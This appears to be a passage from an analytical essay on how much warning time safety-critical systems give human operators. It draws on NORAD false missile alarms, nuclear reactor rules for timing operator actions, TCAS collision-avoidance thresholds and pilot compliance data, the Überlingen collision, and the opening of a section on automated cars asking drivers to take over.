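On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning screens showed a simulated Soviet attack from a test scenario that had somehow got into the operational computer. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter. The White House aide William Odom passed the memo on with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. (A later National Security Archive posting gives the number as 1,400 ballistic missiles.) NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began the alert procedures. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president.

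Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. Through direct links to the sensors, they could see that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and that the radars had found no submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. In under six minutes, the conference concluded that the attack was not real.

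Other accounts time the alarm differently. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to state its confidence that no attack was under way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that the whole correction took three minutes, but that figure may be how long the data ran. Eight minutes after a satellite detection would be minute 9 on Blair's schedule, when the president's briefing begins.

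By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports instead that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The memo is the better source, since Brown wrote it within two weeks and could question the commands involved, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

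He also assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. But test data passed as real by other routes twice in two days the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The second time, an operator in Australia had set a switch to the wrong position. NORAD had told everyone about the test 72 hours beforehand, so the staff recognised the mistake quickly, and no forces reacted.

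The next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980, lasted much longer. The times below combine Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) with the clock times in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start engines |
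| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles attributed to BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles |
| About 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference to review the displays |
| About 26 | The duty officer upgraded it to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific airborne command post began to launch |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

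NORAD's own screens never showed an attack. They received warning data by a different route from the other command centres, whose data passed through a small computer that reformatted it. That computer should have sent a string of zeros when there was nothing to report, but a fault was inserting random 2s. The sensors' direct displays were also blank, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, according to Brown.

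That probably explains the slow pace. If the attack had been real, the threat assessment conference would have met at about the time the first warheads landed. In the meantime, the presidential command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off before the senior watch officer told it to hold, according to a fact sheet that the national security adviser Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. The Pacific command aircraft did take off, after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed up for several hours.

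The fault had appeared briefly on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. It recurred on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. SAC crews again went to their aircraft, and some started their engines. The presidential command aircraft did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD reported no confidence within about three minutes, and SAC ended the alert after 17.

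SAC started bomber engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground were easy targets and crews could always switch the engines off again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then required SAC to wait, before starting engines, until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct data came from the sensors. NORAD also moved to a backup computer, and the command centres kept a telephone line open so that staff could ask about a strange display.

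Brown remained confident that the human safeguards would prevent any irreversible act, but auditors at the US General Accounting Office (GAO) were less comfortable. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO blamed poor management and inadequate computers for wider failings in the system. In 1985 GAO officials testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The immediate cause of the false alerts was a 46-cent chip, but the repairs to hardware, test procedures and facilities cost more than $16 million.

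The safeguards worked in these cases partly because the errors arose in computers downstream of the sensors, so staff could resolve them by checking the sensors. Checking the sensors does not help when the sensor itself is wrong. According to the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979, and a threat assessment conference followed.

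A real launch can also be ambiguous for a few minutes. In March 1980, US sensors detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when both missiles turned out to be landing in Kamchatka, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). In work summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a computer fault coinciding with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have ended much worse.

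### Deciding now and launching later

Under one proposal, the president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight and the command system was still intact, but the launch would take place only after the first warheads were due to land. The launch order that Blair describes already includes a launch time. An order given at minute 17 for execution at minute 35 would allow 18 minutes to discover a mistake. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so by minute 35 there should be little doubt about whether the attack was real.

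This is an imposed delay, like the trading pauses that stock exchanges impose when markets fall. It gives everyone more time to find out that the decision was wrong, although the president has no more time to make it. The delay would have been just long enough for the alarm of 3 June 1980, which lasted 33 minutes.

Waiting could mean losing the land-based missiles before they are launched, because their silos are among the most likely targets. An enemy that expected the United States to wait might also be more willing to attack. The planners of BMEWS had counted on warning and quick retaliation to discourage a first strike. But according to Blair, US submarines would not begin to fire until 35 to 40 minutes, and bombers would arrive hours later. A delay to minute 35 would therefore not hold up the submarines. Whether the delay is worth the risk to the land-based missiles depends on how much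 they add to deterrence when submarines can already retaliate.

A delay between the launch order and the launch would be useless without a reliable way to stop the missiles, and Lewis describes the present order as impossible to countermand once sent. Someone also has to choose the default action if communications fail during the delay. If the missiles launch unless a cancellation arrives, an ordinary breakdown could turn a false alarm into a war. Hayes reports that burst water pipes caused significant system outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011.

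If the missiles instead stay in place until a second order arrives, they are behind an approval gate, and an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the people able to give that order. Soviet leaders worried about such an attack in the 1980s, and their answer was Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic strike under set conditions, such as lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions. In principle, it would have let them wait out a doubtful warning and still retaliate. But a few officers in a deep bunker controlled the last step, and when Blair learned of the system, he was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people and so much automation, according to the National Security Archive.

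## The thirty-minute rule in nuclear control rooms

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat, so pumps have to keep water flowing over it. If a pipe breaks, the warning time depends on how fast the water escapes, how much is left and how quickly the fuel heats it. Unlike missile warning planners, who could not change the distance to Russia, reactor designers can add time by installing a bigger tank, so they can decide before construction how much time the operators will have.

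### The British rule

Western European regulators want nuclear plant operators to have about half an hour before they must act on a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, sets out the British version. Once a fault requires protection, automatic systems should keep the plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without an operator having to start, adjust or stop them. A cooling system should therefore start automatically and have enough water to run unaided for that long.

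In Britain, the 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that protection is needed. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts them from the fault. If the alarm comes 5 minutes after the fault, operators have 30 minutes from the alarm under the British rule but only 25 under the European one.

The designer makes a cautious estimate of how long the crew needs to notice the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. The required time, H, is that estimate or 30 minutes, whichever is longer. If the estimate is 12 minutes, the margin is 18 minutes, and inspectors consider whether that covers the uncertainty in the estimate. After H has passed, the crew must still have time to finish its task before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

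During the first half hour, operators may start a safety system before the automatic controls do, or restart one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing signal. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing a large number of alarms. The rule therefore protects the plant from hasty actions by operators as well as giving them time. It resembles Inagaki's rule for allocating time-critical tasks, except that the designer applies it years in advance.

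The rule applies to design basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant's designers must plan for. ONR expects new plants to meet the rule as far as is reasonably practicable, and allows exceptions if the operating company can justify them.

| Case | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| An existing plant relies on earlier action by operators | Automation is not reasonably practicable, the alarms are unmistakable, the action is simple, operators train for it regularly and can see whether it worked, and there is time to spare |
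| A worker outside the control room has a simple task, such as stopping a crane | The worker is already engaged in the job, gets a clear signal, has little or nothing to decide and has everything needed to hand |
| Staff at a chemical plant protect themselves by leaving | An analysis supports the time claimed for the evacuation |
| An accident goes beyond the design basis | A realistic estimate of the response time, which inspectors should treat with considerable caution because operators have met such accidents only in exercises |

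If the control room has to send someone into the plant, the designer must allow 30 minutes for diagnosis and add time for communication, travel and the work itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum for such tasks. ONR accepts 60 minutes as an assumption early in a design, but warns that it may be too short.

### The American standard

In 1973 a committee of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) drafted a standard on when a designer may rely on an operator instead of an automatic system. The first draft was based on a "ten-minute rule", which *Safety Related Operator Action*, a review by Bott and Haas for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes as a habit among designers and regulators with no written basis. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the draft in April 1974. It wanted more automation and suggested margins as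 long as an hour. A trial version in 1976 set 10 minutes for the more frequent accidents and 20 for the rest, although the committee recognised it had no data to justify those values.

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the lack of a time criterion for operator actions as issue B-17. *Item B-17* includes a cost-benefit analysis from 1982. The NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On those assumptions, automating more actions at 143 plants would cost $72 million and avoid a total radiation dose of 7,800 person-rem. The staff said a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

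The first full edition of the standard, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time tests that a manual action had to pass before a safety analysis could count on it, or "credit" it. By 1991 a working group was checking the tests against newer data, and the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to settle issue B-17, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without imposing the standard or any other new requirements, because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the problem.

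The 1994 revision divides the crew's time into two intervals. The diagnosis interval runs from the first alarm to the earliest moment at which the analysis may credit an operator's action. Until then, automatic systems must do everything safety requires. The operator interval covers the action and grows with n, the number of separate manipulations, such as opening a valve or starting a pump. *Evaluation of the NPP Operator Cognitive Workload during an Emergency* (Da Silva, Alvarenga and Coelho, 2003) gives the values in the table.

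| Expected frequency at one reactor | Diagnosis interval (minutes) | Operator interval (minutes) | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years or more often | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

For work outside the control room, the operator interval is 30 + n minutes. The analyst then adds the time the equipment and the plant take to respond. If the plant would exceed a design limit before this total time has passed, the action fails the test, and the designer has to automate it or change the plant.

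ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) presents these intervals as minimum values for designers and warns against using them as actual operator times in procedures or training. But it allows performance data to be used as an exception. ANS reaffirmed this edition three times, most recently in 2017.

Its replacement, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the times of manual actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024. Measurement, once the exception, now seems to be the normal method. A fixed table gives two plants the same time for the same type of accident and number of manipulations, even if one has a much worse control room. A validated time applies only to the plant, procedure and staffing for which it was validated. If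 any of these changes, someone has to check the time again, which is presumably why the standard covers tracking.

### When the tank runs dry

In a loss-of-coolant accident at a pressurised-water reactor, a pipe breaks and pumps inject water from a storage tank to keep the fuel covered. The water flows out through the break and collects at the bottom of the containment building. Before the tank empties, operators or an automatic system must switch the pumps from injection to recirculation, so that they draw on the collected water instead. If the switch comes too late, the pumps run dry and the fuel loses its cooling.

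According to an industry white paper, the switch was expected within "30-minutes or so", depending on the plant and the size of the break. In comments on the paper, NRC (2008) staff asked whether the 30 minutes ran from the start of the event or from the first indication of it.

Tank sizes and flow rates vary, so this example uses round numbers. The tank holds 1,400 cubic metres of usable water, and the pumps draw 50 cubic metres a minute after a large break and 20 after a smaller one. The first alarm sounds a minute after the break, and a low-tank alarm sounds when 500 cubic metres are left. The crew has to wait for the second alarm before switching the pumps to the water that has collected below, because until then there is too little of it to draw on. The switch takes six manipulations, and the new flow needs a minute to establish. Both breaks are in the rarest class, so the 1994 standard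 requires 20 minutes for diagnosis and 11 for the action (5 plus one for each manipulation).

| Minutes after the break | Large break | Smaller break |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Low-tank alarm | 18 | 45 |
| Diagnosis interval ends | 21 | 21 |
| Earliest credited start of the switch | 21 | 45 |
| Last manipulation finished | 32 | 56 |
| Recirculation established | 33 | 57 |
| Tank empty | 28 | 70 |
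| Time to spare | −5 | 13 |

The designer may rely on the crew to make the switch after the smaller break but not after the large one. Automating the switch would solve the problem. Adding 250 cubic metres of water and moving the low-tank alarm up to 600 would also give the crew exactly enough time, but any real design would need time to spare.

A third solution is to count the manipulations differently. According to the white paper, the standard did not clearly define a "discrete manipulation". For accidents combined with a computer failure, the white paper proposed counting opening two valves and starting a pump as one manipulation if all the controls were on a single touch screen. If the six steps in this example counted as one, the operator interval would fall from 11 minutes to 6 and the manual switch would just pass. Grouping the controls might well make the crew faster, but only a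 timed trial could show whether it saved five minutes.

The British rule leads to the same conclusions by different reasoning. After the large break, the tank is empty at minute 28, less than 30 minutes after the first alarm, so the switch must be automatic. After the smaller break, the crew has nothing to do until minute 45. The low-tank alarm does not start another 30-minute period, but the company still has to show that 25 minutes are enough to make the switch.

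B-17 arose partly because some American plants left this switch to operators. By the time of the 1982 analysis, the NRC required newer plants to automate it.

### Timing the crew

American fire rules for older plants require one set of safe-shutdown equipment to survive a fire. If two sets share an area, a plant can, for example, protect them with a three-hour fire barrier, or keep them more than 20 feet apart with no combustibles between them and install fire detectors and automatic suppression. Some plants could not do this, so they requested exemptions and proposed sending operators to work the equipment by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives regulatory staff guidance on judging such requests.

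The crew must diagnose the problem and complete the action between the first cue and the damage that would occur without the action. Completing it includes fetching tools and checking that the action worked. For preventive actions, the fire is often the only cue, so the crew needs little or no further diagnosis. Reactive actions take longer to diagnose because the crew must first notice what has gone wrong, such as a valve closing by itself, and then find the right response.

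Operators then do a timed walk-through of the job, carrying out as much of it as they can. One success in three attempts is enough to show that an action is feasible. To show that it is reliable, different crews have to succeed repeatedly under somewhat different conditions. To set a margin for conditions that a walk-through cannot reproduce, the NRC brought together a panel of experts, who met twice in the spring of 2004 and used their judgement to estimate how many minutes various difficulties would add to each step.

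Crews can use a simulator for actions inside the control room. The 2008 white paper proposed calculating a time, checking it on a simulator and then monitoring how crews performed. The NRC staff wanted the simulations to run in real time and asked for guidance on what to do if the crews failed. They also questioned the plan to leave validation until after the NRC had approved the licence. That objection seems right, because the designer can no longer cheaply install a bigger tank if the crews prove too slow after the plant is built.

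Calculation alone can give an inaccurate estimate of how long operators need. Da Silva and colleagues studied the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube at Angra 1, a Brazilian reactor, which has 35 steps in the first half-hour. They divided each step into small acts of reading, deciding and reaching, some only a fraction of a second long, and added up the times. For the busiest minute, a simple model gave 31 seconds of work, while one that included the mental effort of keeping track of the task gave 48 seconds. Timed simulator runs for a neighbouring reactor, Angra 2, were close to the second model's results for that plant. Sharing the work with the foreman and a second operator would reduce the 48 seconds to about 25, so the time needed also depends on how many people are on shift.

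### Where the thirty minutes came from

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of the time operators need, since such an analysis would give a different answer for every plant and event. It describes the rule as accepted international practice and as a design principle meant to make engineers provide large enough safety systems. These are reasonable grounds for using a round number, but they don't explain why it should be 30 rather than 20 or 40.

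The American committee looked for data. Bott and Haas wrote that there was so little because serious accidents were rare, automatic systems already handled most of the urgent actions, and human responses under severe stress were very hard to measure. Simulators could supply more cases, but researchers then had to show that people behave the same way in real accidents, a problem that also affects simulator studies of drivers. Oak Ridge planned to collect records of real events at operating plants and compare them with simulator results.

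Ten control room teams then went through seven simulated events at a pressurised-water reactor. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports a second set of exercises, at a boiling-water reactor. Most responses came within the draft standard's intervals. The draft gave crews more time for more severe events, but responses did not get systematically slower as severity increased, so the exercises supported the general length of the intervals but not the reason for varying them. Operators also left out more than 5% of the required actions, although the data on this were limited. That is at least five times the failure rate that the NRC assumed for B-17, and a longer interval helps only if the crew uses it to notice what it has missed.

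The 1994 intervals have a better basis because they draw on simulator measurements by the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, and the reactor maker Westinghouse. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes the values as estimates at the 95% level, pooled from several pressurised-water plants. Operators at a plant with a poor control room could take longer than these estimates.

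Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean engineering company, think that 30 minutes is too strict for simple actions. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system for treatment. Safety analyses for several Korean reactors assume that no operator responds for 30 minutes. The NRC allowed analyses of the American design on which those reactors are based to assume operator action after 10 minutes. The 1994 standard sets the delay at 7 or 14 minutes if one manipulation ends the leak, depending on how often the analyst expects such a break. Assuming a longer delay makes the calculated leak larger and leaves less margin below the legal limits.

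This is a good argument against applying 30 minutes to every analysis, but it doesn't show that the rule makes plants less safe, because a real crew can still stop the leak after 7 minutes. Lee and colleagues want further checks before applying the shorter times to operating Korean reactors. American practice also suggests that some exceptions are workable. The white paper lists several manual actions that the NRC had approved for operators to take in under 15 minutes, including shutting down the reactor by hand in some cases when the automatic shutdown fails.

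The opposite criticism is that a fixed period may be too short for a confusing event. The 1994 table bases diagnosis time on how rare an accident is, so a fairly common fault gets 5 minutes even if the instruments contradict one another. For accidents combined with a computer failure, the white paper argued that two separate alarms would let a crew diagnose the situation in about one minute, the time it takes to make one manipulation. The NRC staff found this unrealistic, because such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the crew down.

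ONR's rule partly answers this criticism, since a designer who expects diagnosis to take 50 minutes has to allow 50. But this only helps if the designer foresees the confusion. ONR therefore wants the estimate to include time for the crew to work out what is happening, and recommends testing whether a small delay would suddenly make the outcome much worse. It also warns inspectors that time may not be the main influence on how well operators perform. Training, procedures and displays can matter more, because a crew that has misunderstood an accident may spend the extra minutes making it worse.

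## Collision alerts in airliners

Two airliners flying towards each other can close at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles a minute. A collision alert that gave half an hour's warning, as the reactor rule does, would have to cover every aircraft within 600 nautical miles, and almost all of them would pass safely. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) therefore warns pilots only when less than a minute remains. Since 2005, international rules have required TCAS on airliners with more than 19 passenger seats.

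TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Airlines and regulators began looking for such a system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, several systems built in the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have given so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them.

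TCAS detects other aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft to radar. Once a second, it sends out a signal, and nearby transponders reply, usually with their aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

### Setting the threshold in seconds

TCAS estimates the time to closest approach, called tau, from the distance and the closing speed:

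tau in seconds = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

Two aircraft closing at 960 knots reach a tau of 30 seconds when they are 8 miles apart, and two closing at 480 knots reach it at 4 miles. If the alarm went off at a fixed distance of 4 miles, the slower pair would get 30 seconds' warning and the faster pair only 15. A second tau measures vertical closure, so aircraft 2,000 feet apart in height and closing at 4,000 feet a minute have a vertical tau of 30 seconds.

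Tau works badly when aircraft converge slowly. If one airliner were overtaking another at a closing speed of 20 knots, an alarm with a 35-second threshold would not go off until they were about 1,200 feet apart. The formula also assumes that the closing speed stays constant. If one aircraft then turned and the closing speed rose to 120 knots, they would have 6 seconds left. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance. At cruising altitude, it alerts the crew by the time another aircraft at a similar height is 1.1 miles away, however slowly the two are closing. It likewise uses a fixed height difference for aircraft that are converging slowly in the vertical direction.

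The alerts come in two stages. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prepares the crew, who should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows 10 to 15 seconds later and tells them, for example, to climb, descend or level off. According to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), TCAS never tells a crew to turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew goes up and the other down.

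The FAA gives these thresholds for TCAS II version 7.1, whose standards date from 2008:

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Minimum distance for resolution advisory (nautical miles) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 300 |
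| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |

Longer thresholds would give crews more time but also more unnecessary alerts. TCAS can delay an advisory by up to 5 seconds to avoid a false alarm. It can do this for an aircraft in level flight when another is climbing or descending quickly towards it, because the other aircraft may be about to level off at the next altitude, 1,000 feet away.

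### The five-second assumption

The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot will begin to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first resolution advisory, accelerating at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If the advisory then becomes stronger or changes direction, they assume the pilot will respond within 2.5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute.

In this example, two aircraft are flying level at the same height. One takes 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, then gains 25 feet every second. In the table, warning time starts at the resolution advisory. The table omits the reporting delay, which is usually short because TCAS updates once a second. Execution time is how long the manoeuvre takes to produce TCAS's target separation.

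| Seconds | Cruising altitude, one crew responds | Lowest band, one crew responds | Lowest band, both crews respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time (W) | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Execution time (e) | 25.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Lead time (L) | 9.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Required time (H) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Margin (L − H) | 4.5 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

This is a hard case, since aircraft that already differ in height need a smaller manoeuvre, but it shows how much separation near the ground depends on both crews responding. A pilot who starts 5 seconds late loses 125 feet of separation, which leaves about 585 feet of a possible 710 at cruising altitude and about 85 feet of a possible 210 in the lowest altitude band.

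### How pilots respond

Few pilots meet the assumption in practice. Between June 2005 and January 2006, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston in about 200,000 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm, who worked there, analysed responses to only the climb advisories.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is a similar study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Michalski and Drozdowski could assess just over 1,000 of the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Their strict method compares an aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed required. Their lenient method requires only the speed a pilot could have reached by then after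 taking 5 seconds to react.

| Response (%) | Boston, climb advisories | Europe, climb advisories, strict | Europe, climb advisories, lenient | Europe, all types, strict | Europe, all types, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As required | 13 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 55 |
| Too slow or weak, or none | 63 | 58 | 65 | 24 | 40 |
| Wrong direction | 24 | 18 | 3 | 34 | 1 |
| Too strong | Not given | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

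The two European methods differ most in how many pilots they count as going the wrong way. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, often issued while the aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute who responds exactly as the designers assume is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after 8 seconds, and the strict method can count that as a response in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many wrong-way responses, but they want data from the aircraft themselves to check this.

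Slow and weak responses are harder to explain away. In Europe, at most about a third of pilots complied with climb and descend advisories under either method, and allowing more time did not raise that share. Of 38 aircraft that were flying level when TCAS issued a climb or descend advisory, only 2 met even the lenient standard after 8 seconds, and 24 had not responded at all. The 8-second mark is approximate because the radar data were updated only every 4 seconds, but under the strict method many pilots had still not reached the required speed after 16 seconds.

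Pilots may ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss them. Kuchar and Drumm think this explains some of the wrong-way responses around Boston, where controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by eye in good weather. The FAA likewise attributes most failures to respond to pilots who had the other aircraft in sight or were making parallel approaches. This explanation fits the European data less well. Above 29,000 feet, where a pilot is less likely to see the other aircraft in time, pilots gave the required response to only 4 of 28 climb advisories, as measured by the strict method.

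Pilots also had trouble with changed instructions. Most second advisories in the European data relaxed the first one, but about 30 told the pilot to manoeuvre harder or reverse direction. In more than half of those cases, the pilot's response was too weak or in the wrong direction when measured at 8 seconds, although the designers allow 2.5 seconds for a reaction.

TCAS still reduces the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, according to the FAA's safety studies, and even a slow response often increases the separation between aircraft. But the FAA warns that the benefit falls significantly when pilots do not respond as expected. The 5-second figure is better read as a target for pilots than as a measurement of how quickly most of them respond.

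### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS. Problems and errors at the air traffic control centre had left them on a collision course at 36,000 feet, and the centre's conflict alert was degraded. Kuchar and Drumm give the following sequence, based on the German accident report.

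| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller began telling the Russian crew to descend |
| About 35 | Before he had finished, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| After that | The DHL crew followed TCAS and descended, while the Russian crew followed the controller and also descended |
| Shortly afterwards | TCAS told the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster |
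| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,940 feet |

The advisory came on time, since 35 seconds is the threshold at that altitude. There was also enough time to manoeuvre. If the Russian crew had stayed at 36,000 feet, the descending DHL aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet below them.

The crews and the controller lacked agreement on whom to obey. The Russian crew had one instruction to descend and another to climb, and even with a few more seconds' warning they would not have known which had priority. The controller could not be expected to know that TCAS had issued a conflicting instruction. According to the FAA, most controllers learn of a resolution advisory only when a pilot reports it, and pilots are sometimes slow to do so.

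TCAS could in principle have reversed both advisories, telling the Russian crew to descend and the DHL crew to climb. Version 7, then in use, allowed this only if four conditions held:

- The aircraft requesting the reversal had priority, which went to the one with the lower transponder address.
- The current advisory would not produce enough separation.
- The reversed advisory would.
- The aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

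The Russian aircraft had priority, and its TCAS calculated the two aircraft's future separation as if the Russian crew were climbing, so it predicted a miss until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft priority would probably not have prevented the collision, because the two stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they descended.

Researchers in Europe identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisory, and a collision or near miss followed. Eurocontrol estimated that such situations occurred more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. Near Boston in April 2005, an airliner followed a TCAS instruction to descend while a nearby aircraft without TCAS also descended. TCAS reversed its instruction as the two passed each other, 100 feet apart vertically and 0.3 miles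 apart horizontally.

### Clearer orders and faster corrections

FAA guidance now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, as it did for the Russian crew. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would be unsafe, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not contradict it, and is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the manoeuvre is over. This rule saves time because nobody has to discuss who has authority during the last 35 seconds, but it works only if both crews follow it.

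MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) examined two changes that deal with crews who go the wrong way, one of them to the reversal logic. Under the European proposal that Kuchar and Drumm describe, TCAS would check whether its own aircraft was following the advisory and would drop the 100-foot condition. With this logic, TCAS would have issued reversals at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Reversals remain risky because a pilot who responds late to the second instruction may still be correcting for the first when the aircraft meet.

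The other change replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old advisory always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but *TCAS II version 7.1* recounts that many pilots did the opposite. The new one, like Inagaki's "Go" or "Abort" display, tells the pilot directly what to do. However, it also makes some aircraft level off when a smaller change would have been enough, which controllers may not expect.

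Some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot that can fly the advisory, which could remove the pilot's reaction time. The usual procedure is still to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Recorded responses are a good argument for automation, especially at low altitude, where the margin can be negative. But TCAS has no information about dangerous weather, aircraft without transponders or what a controller has just said. Kuchar and Drumm cite this as a major reason regulators certified it only to advise. Pilots would therefore still need to be able to override an automatic manoeuvre, and they would have only seconds to recognise a mistake.

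The successor to TCAS is ACAS X, which EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) covers in an expanded section. Its designers use a computer to work out the best advisory for each situation in advance, based on a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, instead of writing the rules by hand. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) discuss the technical problems that must be solved before regulators accept such systems. One difficulty is predicting what the pilot will do. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations that treat every encounter alike can underestimate the risk of collision where a pilot is unlikely to respond.

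## Cars that ask the driver to take over

A driver who has to take over from an automated car may be reading a newspaper, whereas a pilot who gets a collision advisory is already flying the aircraft or supervising its autopilot. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how long drivers take to resume control, nearly all of them in driving simulators.

Most studies of these cars concern conditional automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls Level 3. At this level the car steers and brakes, and the driver may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. The car does this when it approaches something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. At Level 2 the car also steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

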